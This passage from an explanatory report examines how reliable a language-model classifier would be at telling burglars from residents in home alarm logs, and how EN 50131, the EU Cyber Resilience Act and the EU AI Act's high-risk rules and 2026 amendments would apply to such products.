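The assumption that new cases resemble old ones is also doubtful in a home, because habits change with the seasons and a burglar chooses when and how to enter. Li tried thresholds from one dataset on another in eight tests. Wrong actions stayed below 5 per cent in every test, but in one the share of alerts handled correctly fell to 4.3 per cent. A classifier using thresholds from another home might likewise avoid wrong actions mainly by rarely giving an answer.

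### What standards and European law require

EN 50131, the European series of standards for intruder alarms, has four grades, based on how knowledgeable and well equipped an intruder the system should withstand. A high grade is evidence about the alarm equipment, but it would not show that a language model can distinguish a burglar from a resident by reading the alarm's log.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, lists smart door locks, security cameras, baby monitors, alarm systems and general-purpose virtual assistants for the home as "important" products (European Union, 2024). According to the law firm CMS's guide, *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, makers of ordinary connected products such as coffee machines can certify them without an outside body. Makers of locks, cameras and alarms can avoid an outside examination only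 by following an approved European standard.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation 2025/2392* (2025) categorizes a product by its core functionality. An alarm hub would count as an important product, while a lighting hub that also comments on unusual events might not. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the main duties apply from 11 December 2027. They should make it harder to forge or block messages from the back door sensor, but they set no limit on false alarms.

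The EU AI Act is more relevant to reliability, because its rules for "high-risk" systems cover accuracy and the quality of test data. For products, a system is high-risk if it is a product that certain EU laws require an outside body to assess, or a safety component of such a product.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience or automation do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

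A classifier that watches for smoke or intruders could well meet this definition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, give "monitoring and detection of situations which may lead to physical harm" as an example of a safety function and count missed detections and false alarms as possible failures. Under the draft, most smart-home appliances are expected to fall outside the definition, but door locks and thermostats are possible exceptions. A remote service or software update can also qualify, so running the model on a company's servers would not exempt it.

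A company's description of its product also matters because, under the draft, the intended purpose comes from the instructions, technical documents and sales materials. An advertisement that promises to recognise break-ins is therefore evidence of a safety function. A label such as "for convenience only" is not decisive, because the consequences of failure count separately. In the European Commission's example, software that makes a gas appliance more efficient is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

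Many home products may not meet the condition about outside assessment. Wi-Fi cameras and alarm hubs are radio equipment, and according to the draft, manufacturers can assess the safety of such equipment themselves. Under the July regulation, outside assessments that concern only other risks, such as radio interference, also don't count. A home classifier could therefore be a safety component without being high-risk.

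Where the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can satisfy the rules on cybersecurity, but not the separate requirement for accuracy. The high-risk duties begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.
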